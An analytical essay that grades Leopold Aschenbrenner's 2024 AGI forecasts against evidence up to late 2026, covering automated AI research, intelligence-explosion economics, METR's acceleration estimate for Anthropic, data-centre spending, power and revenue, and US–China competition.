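| Models finish most entry-level tasks with nobody cleaning up afterwards | Unproven, with a month left |

AGI Friday accepts the exam reading "absolutely" and finds the rest ambiguous. But on that reading, Aschenbrenner would have been predicting something that had nearly happened. He wrote in the same essay that GPT-4 already did well on most standard school and college aptitude tests.

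Edison marks the forecast as on track, citing scores of about 83% for GPT-5.4 on GDPval, a benchmark of knowledge work, and about 80% for Claude Fable 5 on a coding benchmark. But Edison would change the verdict to "wrong" only if, by the end of 2026, frontier models still cannot complete most representative entry-level tasks from start to finish without human clean-up. That requires evidence about real jobs, and if nobody collects it, the forecast will stay marked as on track.

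Someone who did collect it would still have to choose the tasks. OpenAI's rates can illustrate this, although they come from a research laboratory and not from entry-level office work. The agents' average success was about 75% on monitoring and technical questions, and about 30% on launching runs, building environments and writing code to serve models. Suppose a job consists of a share s of the easier kind and 1 − s of the harder kind. The expected success rate is then

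0.30 + 0.45 × s

which passes one half when s is above 0.44. An office where people spend half their time watching dashboards and answering questions would find that the agent does most of the job. One where they spend a third of it that way would find the opposite. Both would be grading the same agent on the same evidence.

The AGI forecast has the same weakness, with more at stake. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that people were watering down the term, and insisted on a system that could "fully" do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Edison proposes to mark the forecast wrong if no system has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by January 2028, and asks readers to help define "meaningful". OpenAI's agents might already pass Edison's test, but they are nowhere near meeting Aschenbrenner's definition, so anyone who grades the forecast in 2028 should use Aschenbrenner's.

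Even if the outcome is clear, his confidence can't be scored, because he gave no probability. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If no such system exists at the end of 2027, someone who had said 33% would score 0.11 and someone who had said 90% would score 0.81. If one does exist, the scores would be 0.45 and 0.01. He wrote both "strikingly plausible", which could stand for the lower probability, and "we are on course for AGI by 2027", which could stand for the higher one.

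## The forecast of ten years' progress in one

Aschenbrenner forecasts AGI by 2027. He then expects companies to put copies of it to work on AI research, where they could make ten years' worth of human progress in algorithmic efficiency in a year or less. At his rate of half an OOM a year, ten years of progress come to 5 OOMs, about as many as he counts from GPT-4 to the end of 2027. He therefore imagines another jump like the one from preschooler to high-school student, this time starting from an expert researcher.

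The idea is much older than the essays. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Sam Altman has speculated about doing a decade's research in a year or even a month, according to Fortune (2025). Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, estimates a thousandfold leap (3 OOMs) in a single year. Aschenbrenner's forecast of 5 OOMs is therefore ambitious even among people who take the idea seriously.

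### One hundred million researchers

He begins by working out how many automated researchers the world's chips could run in 2027.

1. Companies have tens of millions of chips, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100, and each costs about $1 an hour.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's flagship model in early 2024, cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, so $1 buys about 33,000 tokens.
3. Thirty million chips therefore produce about a trillion tokens an hour.
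4. A person thinks at roughly 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so a trillion tokens equal the thinking of about 170 million people. He rounds this to 200 million.
5. Companies keep half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million.

Without rounding, the answer is 83 million. These researchers also work nonstop, so each copy does the hours of about four employees on 40-hour weeks.

The two least certain inputs are the price of a token and the number of tokens equivalent to an hour of human work. Aschenbrenner assumes that the best model of 2027 will cost about as much per token as GPT-4 Turbo did, because prices had roughly held steady from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He calls his figure of 100 tokens a minute a rough estimate. The table varies both inputs by a factor of ten.

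| Tokens per hour of human work | $0.30 per 1,000 tokens | $0.03 | $0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 8.3 million | 83 million | 830 million |
| 60,000 | 830,000 | 8.3 million | 83 million |
| 600,000 | 83,000 | 830,000 | 8.3 million |

His inputs imply that an hour of a researcher's thinking costs $0.18. Figures OpenAI published in November 2026 imply that an hour of agent time for its researchers costs about $50 at list prices. At that price, half of the 30 million chips could run only 300,000 agents. The comparison is rough because an agent may get more done in an hour than a person, but both figures use the prices that customers pay.

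Aschenbrenner also expects the copies to think faster than people. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, has estimated that a company can replace k³ parallel copies of a model with one that runs k² times as fast. Aschenbrenner supposes that models start at 5 times human speed, sets k to 5, and gets about a million researchers at 100 times human speed. This seems to count the starting speed twice. If his initial figure of 100 million is the number of human equivalents, then at 5 times human speed there are only 20 million copies, and dividing by 125 leaves 160,000 faster ones.

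Aschenbrenner says the exact numbers don't matter much beyond showing the idea is plausible. Even 160,000 or 300,000 is far more than the few hundred researchers he counts at a leading laboratory.

### From a millionfold effort to a tenfold pace

Aschenbrenner derives the number of copies and their speed from chips and prices, which other people can check. But he assumes, in a parenthesis, that a million times more research effort would make progress ten times faster, which he says "seems conservative if anything".

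If the pace of progress rises as a power of effort, a millionfold increase that brings a tenfold speed-up implies an exponent of 1/6. Each tenfold increase in effort would then speed progress up by about 47%. On the same rule, replacing 300 people with 300,000 agents, a thousandfold increase, would speed progress up only 3.2-fold, and a decade of progress would take about three years. So the exact numbers matter unless the exponent is higher than the 1/6 the forecast requires.

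He considers several bottlenecks, and thinks the most important is compute for experiments. Researchers test ideas by training models, and 100 million automated researchers would have no more chips for this than people would. He concedes that this rules out a millionfold speed-up, but finds it hard to believe that they couldn't use the chips at least ten times as well. His reasons are that:

- by 2027 a laboratory could run 100,000 experiments at the scale of GPT-4 in a year, so a "small" experiment would be quite informative;
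- colleagues told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most useful experiments would save 3 to 10 times the compute on most projects;
- experienced researchers can often predict a result without running the experiment, and a model that had seen millions of results might do so far better;
- each gain in efficiency makes further experiments cheaper.

Aschenbrenner says that perhaps the most compelling objection came from his friend James Bradbury. Bradbury pointed out that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet about a thousand people inside the labs produce most of the progress, presumably because the academics lack compute. Aschenbrenner replies that many academics work on the wrong problems and don't know the labs' methods. He adds that Google DeepMind reportedly has far more compute for experiments than OpenAI but isn't far ahead. These replies are reasonable,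 but they don't measure how much compute matters.

His first reason also has a weakness. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the measured efficiency gains to inventions whose advantage grows with scale, so small experiments might understate the benefits of the ideas that matter most.

Another bottleneck is the work that still needs people. If agents did 70% of the job instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 3.3 times as fast, and at 90% it would go ten times as fast. Aschenbrenner accepts that the last part of the work may be hard to automate and thinks this would delay the explosion by a couple of years. In his slower timetable, AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026/27. In 2027/28 it can do over 90% of the work and speeds up research by 3 times or more, and in 2028/29 the speedup reaches 10 times or more.

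### Ideas get harder to find

He also accepts that each OOM of progress takes more effort than the last, and he estimates how much more. Algorithms improved about 100-fold in four years, while a leading laboratory's research staff grew perhaps tenfold. One OOM of effort therefore produced 2 OOMs of progress, a ratio r of 2. If r is above 1 and better algorithms let a company run proportionally more researchers, each gain adds more research effort than the next one requires, and progress accelerates.

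*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower ratio. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experimental compute each triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. The difference comes mostly from the inputs. Staff who triple every year increase 81-fold in four years, rather than tenfold, and Aschenbrenner left experimental compute out of his estimate.

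The value of r also determines how long a tenfold pace can last. Suppose automated researchers start at 5 OOMs a year, and the pace is proportional to effort. If effort then stays constant, efficiency after one year has grown by a factor of

(1 + 11.5 / r)^r

where 11.5 is the natural logarithm of 10^5. If effort grows in step with efficiency, because better algorithms let the same chips run more researchers and more experiments, the result is very different.

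| | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort stays constant after the first jump | 1.1 OOMs in a year | 1.7 OOMs in a year |
| Effort grows in step with efficiency | 5 OOMs in a year | Unlimited growth after about two months |

In the first row, the year brings two or three years' worth of progress, so a tenfold speed-up on the first day is not enough for Aschenbrenner's forecast of ten. The forecast also needs a strong feedback loop, in which better algorithms quickly produce more research.

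His fallback is that a millionfold increase in effort is large enough to bring many OOMs even without a self-sustaining loop. But in answering the objection about compute, he already conceded that the increase may make progress only ten times as fast. If so, the first row of the table applies.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

Economists describe the compute problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, adding researchers raises output only up to a limit, and raising that limit takes more chips. The table shows the effect of increasing labour a millionfold while compute stays the same, assuming the two inputs have equal weight.

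| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 320,000x |
| 1 | 1,000x |
| 0.8 | 14x |
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 0 | None |

Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up needs σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, to be at least about 0.77. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when wages rose and computing became much cheaper. If the companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, that suggests compute and labour are easy to substitute.

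On this reasoning, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58. But experiments also have to grow as the best models grow, or researchers learn little about those models from them. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the best models instead of raw compute, they got a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first estimate allows an intelligence explosion, and the second practically rules it out.

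The data are too limited to show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham's paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

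### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by asking what would have to be true for AI progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. The first is the return on research, r, which they put at 1. The second is how much ability rises with algorithmic efficiency, which they put at 6.5 from Epoch AI's capabilities index. The third is how much research effort rises with ability, which would need to be above 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. They have almost no direct evidence of its actual value.

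For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in spring 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. If all of that came from those 16 points, each point added about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. That is less than the required 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

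With r at 1 and a tenfold start, a loop of that strength would still give 1.8 OOMs in the first year, or about three and a half years of ordinary progress. Full automation would probably make the loop stronger, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the productivity gain per point to keep rising.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham's figures imply a factor of less than two. This factor depends heavily on how productive AI makes researchers. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Using those gains in Cunningham's calculation gives a factor of 3.6 to 7, much closer to Naam's estimate.

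Naam expects AI to improve itself without human help eventually, but doubts that this will lead to runaway improvement. He cites OpenAI's data, in which agents succeeded 80% of the time only on research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and a graph from Anthropic that shows no research tasks done entirely by AI. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), he writes that experiments so far suggest more agents solve many problems faster but help much less with harder ones, and that the gains may level off. If that holds for research, 100 million copies may do little better than 300,000, and neither number may be enough to make ten years' progress in one.

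The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes his argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI suddenly became very good at, because both reward persistence and offer many easy gains. This argument better supports faster progress on tasks with checkable results than faster progress across all research. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to such tasks is more likely in the near term than a general one.

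### Whether AI research has already sped up

Until autumn 2026 the evidence was mostly against a large acceleration. In the spring, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Anthropic's estimates then rose quickly. TheZvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in September, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and later at about 1.7 times.

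METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared how fast the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index grew before and after October 2025. Infobae reports that growth was 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR estimated that growth was about twice as fast, and said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI.

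On that guess, Anthropic would have progressed 1.2 times as fast as before without the additional help from AI, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7. This is within the 1.5 to 2 times that Aschenbrenner's slower timetable gives for 2026/27, and is probably the best evidence so far for that timetable.

The result is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR also noted that progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025, and that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check. The newest and strongest models in the data are unreleased, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

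METR's interviews and polls also give a hint about Aschenbrenner's central assumption. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If individual output really rose 12-fold and the company's pace rose 1.7-fold, the exponent relating the two would be about 0.2, close to the 1/6 that Aschenbrenner needs. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence, and one data point is little basis for extending a curve from 12-fold to a millionfold.

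Anthropic's Dario Amodei takes the loop much more seriously than Naam does. Whitfill and Wu quote him as arguing in 2025 that a company could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems would help make better AI systems. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that on 12 September 2026, while METR was still at work, he called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. By his account, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, which is roughly Naam's view.

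Naam expects diminishing returns to absorb most of the gains from better models, while METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Anthropic removed the analysis of those bottlenecks from the published report.

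## The trillion-dollar cluster: forecast spending, power and revenue against the record

A hundred million automated researchers would need chips, electricity and the money to pay for both. Aschenbrenner forecasts all three in a chapter on the race to the "trillion-dollar cluster". A cluster is a group of chips that can train one model together. One of his tables covers the largest training cluster and the other covers the world's total spending on AI, both through 2030.

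### How he built the tables

| Year | Largest cluster, in H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

An H100-equivalent is any quantity of chips with the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Aschenbrenner starts from public estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip with a third to a half of an H100's power, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. He then applies his trend of half an OOM a year, which is tenfold growth every two years. He allows one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, including cooling and networking, so the cluster's power use grows at the same rate.

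At $25,000 per H100, and with chips making up half the cost of a cluster, GPT-4's cluster comes to 10,000 × $25,000 × 2 = $500 million. One 10,000 times as large would cost $5 trillion at the same prices. Aschenbrenner writes that a 35% yearly improvement in compute per dollar would reduce this to about $1 trillion. Eight years of such improvement would reduce it to about $450 billion, and six years, counting from 2024, to about $830 billion. He calls these numbers very rough and expects costs to rise once developers have to build their own power plants.

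| Year | World AI investment | AI chips shipped, in H100-equivalents | Their power, as a share of US electricity | Share of TSMC's 2024 output of advanced wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5 to 10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | Tens of millions | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | Hundreds of millions | 100% | 400% |

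The table uses his best guess that total spending will double each year. This is slower than the threefold growth of the largest cluster because he thinks a few leading laboratories will take a growing share of the world's chips. Doubling from $150 billion in 2024 gives $600 billion in 2026 and $9.6 trillion in 2030, which he rounds down.

The last two columns convert the chip counts into other units. A hundred million H100-equivalents at one kilowatt each draw 100 GW, or 876 terawatt-hours (TWh) over a year, which is about 20% of the roughly 4,250 TWh the United States generates. The chip counts are worldwide, so the 100% for 2030 means that AI around the world would use as much electricity as the United States generates. The other column uses his estimate that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, gets about 35 H100s from each silicon wafer.

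### The forecasts for 2026

| | Forecast for 2026 | Record by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest site, in H100-equivalents | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Its power | 1 GW | 1.2 GW |
| Its cost | Tens of billions | $36 billion in August, when it was three-quarters of its present size |
| World AI investment | $500 billion | About $500 to 730 billion from four companies alone |
| AI chips shipped | Tens of millions | Probably 18 to 33 million |
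| Their power, as a share of US electricity | 5% | 4 to 7%, by his method |
| Share of TSMC's 2024 output | 25% | 11 to 31%, by his method |
| AI revenue at one large technology company | $100 billion run rate | Unproven, and probably late |

The forecasts for the largest cluster came true almost exactly. In September 2024, the Colossus 1 site of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, had 100,000 H100-equivalents. By the end of November 2026, its Colossus 2 site in Memphis had 1.475 million and drew 1,246 MW, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had also passed a million. The lead changes often. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked an Amazon site that Anthropic uses first. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated Colossus 2's capital cost at $35.8 billion in August and projected $58 billion for early 2027.

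Epoch AI also fitted a trend to the record for the largest site since August 2024 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, close to the 3.2-fold in the essays. The match is partly luck, because the fit uses only ten data points, and when Epoch varied them within their likely errors, the rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1. OpenAI's total computing capacity also grew about threefold during 2024, from 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

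However, a data centre is not necessarily one training cluster. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. The record therefore shows that somebody could have built a million-chip cluster in 2026, but not that anybody trained a model on one.

Costs have also fallen more slowly than he assumed. Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with his estimate of $50,000 for GPT-4's cluster. Compute per dollar has therefore improved by about 12% a year over four years, instead of the assumed 35%. At 12% a year, the 2030 cluster would cost about $2 trillion.

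### How much of the spending is for AI

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to spend $720 to 740 billion over the full year. Quartz (2026) puts their capex at $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025. The 2026 total would be about 3.3 times the 2024 figure, about the same growth as from $150 billion to $500 billion in Aschenbrenner's essays. He compares his forecasts with the Manhattan and Apollo programmes, which cost about $100 billion a year in today's money at their peaks, about a seventh of what the four companies expect to spend in 2026.

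These totals include much that has nothing to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Amazon's cloud division spent $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter, and even that pays for some ordinary computing. If none of the $224 billion spent in 2024 was for AI, and non-AI spending has not grown since, the four companies would spend about $500 billion on AI in 2026. This lower bound already meets a forecast meant for the whole world. Worldwide AI spending is probably higher, since some of the 2024 spending clearly went to AI and other companies are building too. SpaceX alone has planned $88 billion for 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times.

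Chip sales offer a second check. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Aschenbrenner estimated that Nvidia gets a little over 60% of the cost of a cluster, so spending on clusters with its chips was about $180 billion a quarter, or $720 billion a year. That total excludes Google's and Amazon's own chips.

He was also right about Nvidia. In 2024 he forecast that the company would take in over $200 billion in 2025, and called it "insane" that analysts expected only $120 to 130 billion. Epoch AI puts its data-centre revenue alone at $131 billion for the nine months to October 2025. Nvidia's total sales were $57 billion in the last of those quarters, so it almost certainly passed $200 billion for the year.

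The chip count needs more estimation. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of the total for the companies it covers, so that total was about 4.5 million. If shipments stayed at that level, they would total 18 million in 2026. If they grew 2.5-fold over the year, the rate Epoch gives for newly sold computing power, they would total about 33 million. The table uses Aschenbrenner's conversions to express this range as shares of electricity and wafers. The wafer share is probably too high, because newer chips provide more computing power per wafer.

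Measured consumption is harder to compare. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW and typically use 60 to 80% of it. That is 107 to 143 TWh a year, or 2.5 to 3.4% of US generation. A few of these sites are abroad, and many smaller ones are missing. Aschenbrenner's forecast for this decade implies at least a 10% increase in American generation, and using all of that increase would take about three or four times what these sites use now.

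### From 2027 to 2030

He expects AI investment to pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' total capex will probably reach that level, and Bank of America estimates up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Spending looks on course to meet these forecasts, but the companies are running short of cash to pay for it. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capex, was $62 billion over the past four quarters, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. The companies' combined market value fell by almost $900 billion after they published these results, according to Finance.ua.

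Together with Oracle, the four companies borrowed $218 billion by selling bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Aschenbrenner expected large bond sales too, but he expected them to follow a surge in AI revenue. In 2024 he wrote that willingness to spend did not seem to be the limit, at least for training clusters. Another two doublings, to $2 trillion in 2028 and beyond, would depend much more on lenders and shareholders than the earlier doublings did.

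The 2028 cluster is less certain than the 2026 one. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expects the largest site at the start of 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. If the size of the largest site then grew 3.3-fold a year, it would reach Aschenbrenner's forecast of 10 million around November 2028, but no known site is due to reach that size.

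Aschenbrenner's 10 GW cluster looks much further off. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's ranking, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, would draw about 2.3 GW for its computers. Plans for OpenAI's Stargate programme, which covers many sites, had reached about 7 GW by the spring of 2026, according to Quartz. Part of the difference is that chips have become more efficient. On Epoch's figures, Hyperion would need about 0.44 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 1 kW in the essays. At that rate, a cluster of 10 million H100-equivalents would need about 4.4 GW. Aschenbrenner expected developers to use any unexpected gain in efficiency to get more compute from the same power.

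Funding might be in place before the data centres are built. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua. At Colossus 2's cost per H100-equivalent, that would buy about 8.7 million of them, almost enough for the whole 2028 cluster. But this is a plan, and Epoch counts a site only once construction has started.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects a much smaller cluster for 2030 than the essays do. It extends the record of clusters instead of training compute. The leading cluster cost about $7 billion and needed about 300 MW in March 2025, and the paper projects $200 billion and 9 GW for June 2030, so both nearly double each year. The projection is at most a fifth of Aschenbrenner's cost and less than a tenth of his power. Two of his assumptions explain much of the gap. He treats all growth in training compute as growth in the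 cluster, although some of it came from longer training runs. He also holds power per unit of compute constant, although efficiency historically improved 1.34-fold a year, or about tenfold over eight years.

### Power or chips

Aschenbrenner thought power would probably be the biggest limit on supply, and chips a smaller one. AI chips took less than a tenth of TSMC's advanced output in 2024, which left plenty of room to grow, while US electricity generation had grown barely 5% in a decade. He proposed using natural gas, and estimated that 1,200 new wells around Pennsylvania would supply a 100 GW cluster and that 40 rigs could drill them in under a year. By his own figures for the output of a well, the cluster would need 1,440 to 2,400 wells, which the same rigs would take 12 to 20 months to drill, but this hardly weakens his argument. He expected turbines and generators to be harder to get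 than gas.

To get power quickly for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI installed gas turbines just over the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests it may have chosen that site because it could get approval faster there, which would fit Aschenbrenner's view that the barriers to building in America are mostly about permits.

He also expected fast memory, and the advanced packaging that connects it to the processor, to limit the supply of chips in the near term. He seems to have been right about memory. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and the company attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

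Power had not stopped chips from reaching users by the autumn of 2026. Nvidia's data-centre sales grew 21% in one quarter, and the company says its largest cloud customers got its newest systems, called Vera Rubin, into production in about a month. If power were the tighter limit overall, customers would own chips they could not switch on and would eventually order fewer. Microsoft did cut its capex forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, but the delay could have been in grid connections, buildings or chips.

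His case is stronger for a single cluster. The largest site holds only 4 to 8% of the chips that manufacturers will probably ship in 2026. A developer with enough money could buy several times as many, but would have no single site that could hold them. Memory seems to limit the world's supply of chips, while power and construction limit how many one company can put in one place.

### The $100 billion in revenue

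Aschenbrenner forecast that a large technology company such as Google or Microsoft would reach a $100 billion run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) from AI by about mid-2026. He extrapolated from OpenAI's run rate, which had reportedly doubled from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. He called the extrapolation very naive, and his date is also slightly early, since doubling every six months from $2 billion in February 2024 gives $100 billion in December 2026.

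He appears to mean the revenue of the large technology companies, but their cloud figures mix AI with ordinary storage and computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud business took in $30.7 billion and Microsoft's Azure $33.2 billion, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Amazon's took in about $46 billion. A $100 billion run rate is $25 billion a quarter, so AI would have to make up 81% of Google's cloud revenue, 75% of Azure's or 54% of Amazon's. Amazon would need the smallest share, but its cloud business was already large before the AI boom. Each company also sells AI outside its cloud division, which would lower these percentages somewhat. These figures don't prove that the forecast missed, but its date has passed and the required shares look high.

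Some of this cloud revenue comes from AI laboratories that rent chips. If a customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays Amazon, the same dollar can appear as AI revenue at both companies.

Microsoft offers a clearer test, because Aschenbrenner explained how it might get there. If a third of its 350 million paying Office subscribers bought an AI add-on at $100 a month, it would earn $140 billion a year. Microsoft's total revenue grew 19% to $92.3 billion in the third quarter, but most of the increase came from Azure. Revenue from everything else rose by only about $16 billion at an annual rate from a year earlier. Subscribers have therefore not bought the add-on on anything like that scale, whatever Microsoft earns from AI in other ways.

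People who grade the essays mostly look at OpenAI and Anthropic, which is not what he forecast, although he did extrapolate from OpenAI's revenue. By their measure the forecast also missed its date, because neither company was claiming a $100 billion run rate by mid-2026, and only their combined total comes near that figure. The run rates are also unaudited and exceed what the companies have earned over a year. If revenue doubles every six months, a company with a $100 billion run rate has earned about $54 billion in the past twelve months.

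### Why spending is easy to check

The essays' forecasts of spending and power are the easiest for outsiders to check. Companies publish their capex every quarter, and satellites photograph the building sites. A megawatt also has an agreed definition, unlike a "smart high-schooler". Large sites take years to build, so people can already compare part of the 2028 forecast with construction under way.

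However, the forecast is about what companies would buy, and they can buy chips without getting the models he expected. The four companies' capex rose 84% in 2025, but the compute used to train the best models grew by less than 0.2 OOMs a year between GPT-4 and that September. Many chips run existing models for customers. In 2024, by Aschenbrenner's account, only about 45,000 of Meta's 350,000 H100s were in its largest training clusters. He also cites the telecoms boom of 1996 to 2001, when companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's money, to show that spending on this scale is possible, but that boom ended in a crash because companies had overestimated demand.

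He thinks it "pretty likely" that AGI will need a cluster of only about $100 billion, or less, so his argument about AGI doesn't depend on the trillion-dollar cluster. At Colossus 2's cost per H100-equivalent, $100 billion would buy about 3.1 million of them. Epoch AI expects a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to pass that size in November 2027. If a developer used the whole site for a three-month training run, the model would be ready in 2028.

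## The government project and the race with China

If a company does train such a model in 2028, Aschenbrenner expects the US government to be in charge of it by then. He calls it "an insane proposition" that Washington would let a startup develop superintelligence, and he devotes much of the second half of the essays to what states will do. He uses orders of magnitude in only one important step of this argument, converting the value of American secrets into compute. The rest is predictions about people, which he supports mainly with comparisons to the atomic bomb, the Gulf War and Covid.

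| Forecast in the 2024 essays | Due | What no compute trend can supply | Record by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key AGI secrets leak to China | June 2025 to June 2026 | How well companies guard secrets | Unproven |
| Open models fall years behind | "in the next couple years" | How fast rivals copy and invent | Missed: 3 to 6 months behind |
| A lead of one to three years decides wars | Once superintelligence exists, about 2030 | How fast research turns into weapons, and what rivals do meanwhile | Cannot yet be tested |
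| A US government AGI project | 2027/28 | How officials see the danger, and what Congress and companies accept | Not yet due; no merger, no trillions |
| A coalition of democracies | With the project | What allies want in return | Not yet due; little sign of one |

### Stolen secrets and copied models

A spy could steal an AI laboratory's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a finished model, and its methods for making the next one. In 2024 Aschenbrenner was more worried about the methods, since a stolen GPT-4 would soon be out of date. He thought that if American laboratories kept their methods secret, the advantage could equal that of a cluster 10 to 100 times as large. At his estimate of half an OOM of efficiency gains a year, that is two to four years of progress.

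Aschenbrenner did not think the laboratories could keep their secrets. Thousands of people had access to secrets that perhaps a few dozen needed, and Google DeepMind rated its own security at level 0 on a scale where even defending against North Korea would take level 3. He wrote that key breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved.

That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders cannot say whether Aschenbrenner was right. Harris's evaluation counts espionage among the details he got right, but one of its readers saw no sign of a state-sponsored attack to steal weights or algorithms. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none occurred. Aschenbrenner's example is a Google employee who stole AI code in 2022 and 2023. The employee was careless, yet his arrest became public only in 2024. A more careful theft in the spring of 2026 might not become public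 for years.

Chinese developers may not have needed to steal much. Edison credits DeepSeek with real advances in model design, and Harris thinks Aschenbrenner's main mistake about China was failing to foresee that it would innovate independently. Aschenbrenner had expected the best methods to stay inside two or three leading companies, and open models, whose weights anyone can download, to trail by a couple of years. In June 2026 Edison put DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max three to six months behind the best proprietary models, at a fraction of the price. Edison marks Aschenbrenner's forecast as wrong, the only such verdict on the scorecard.

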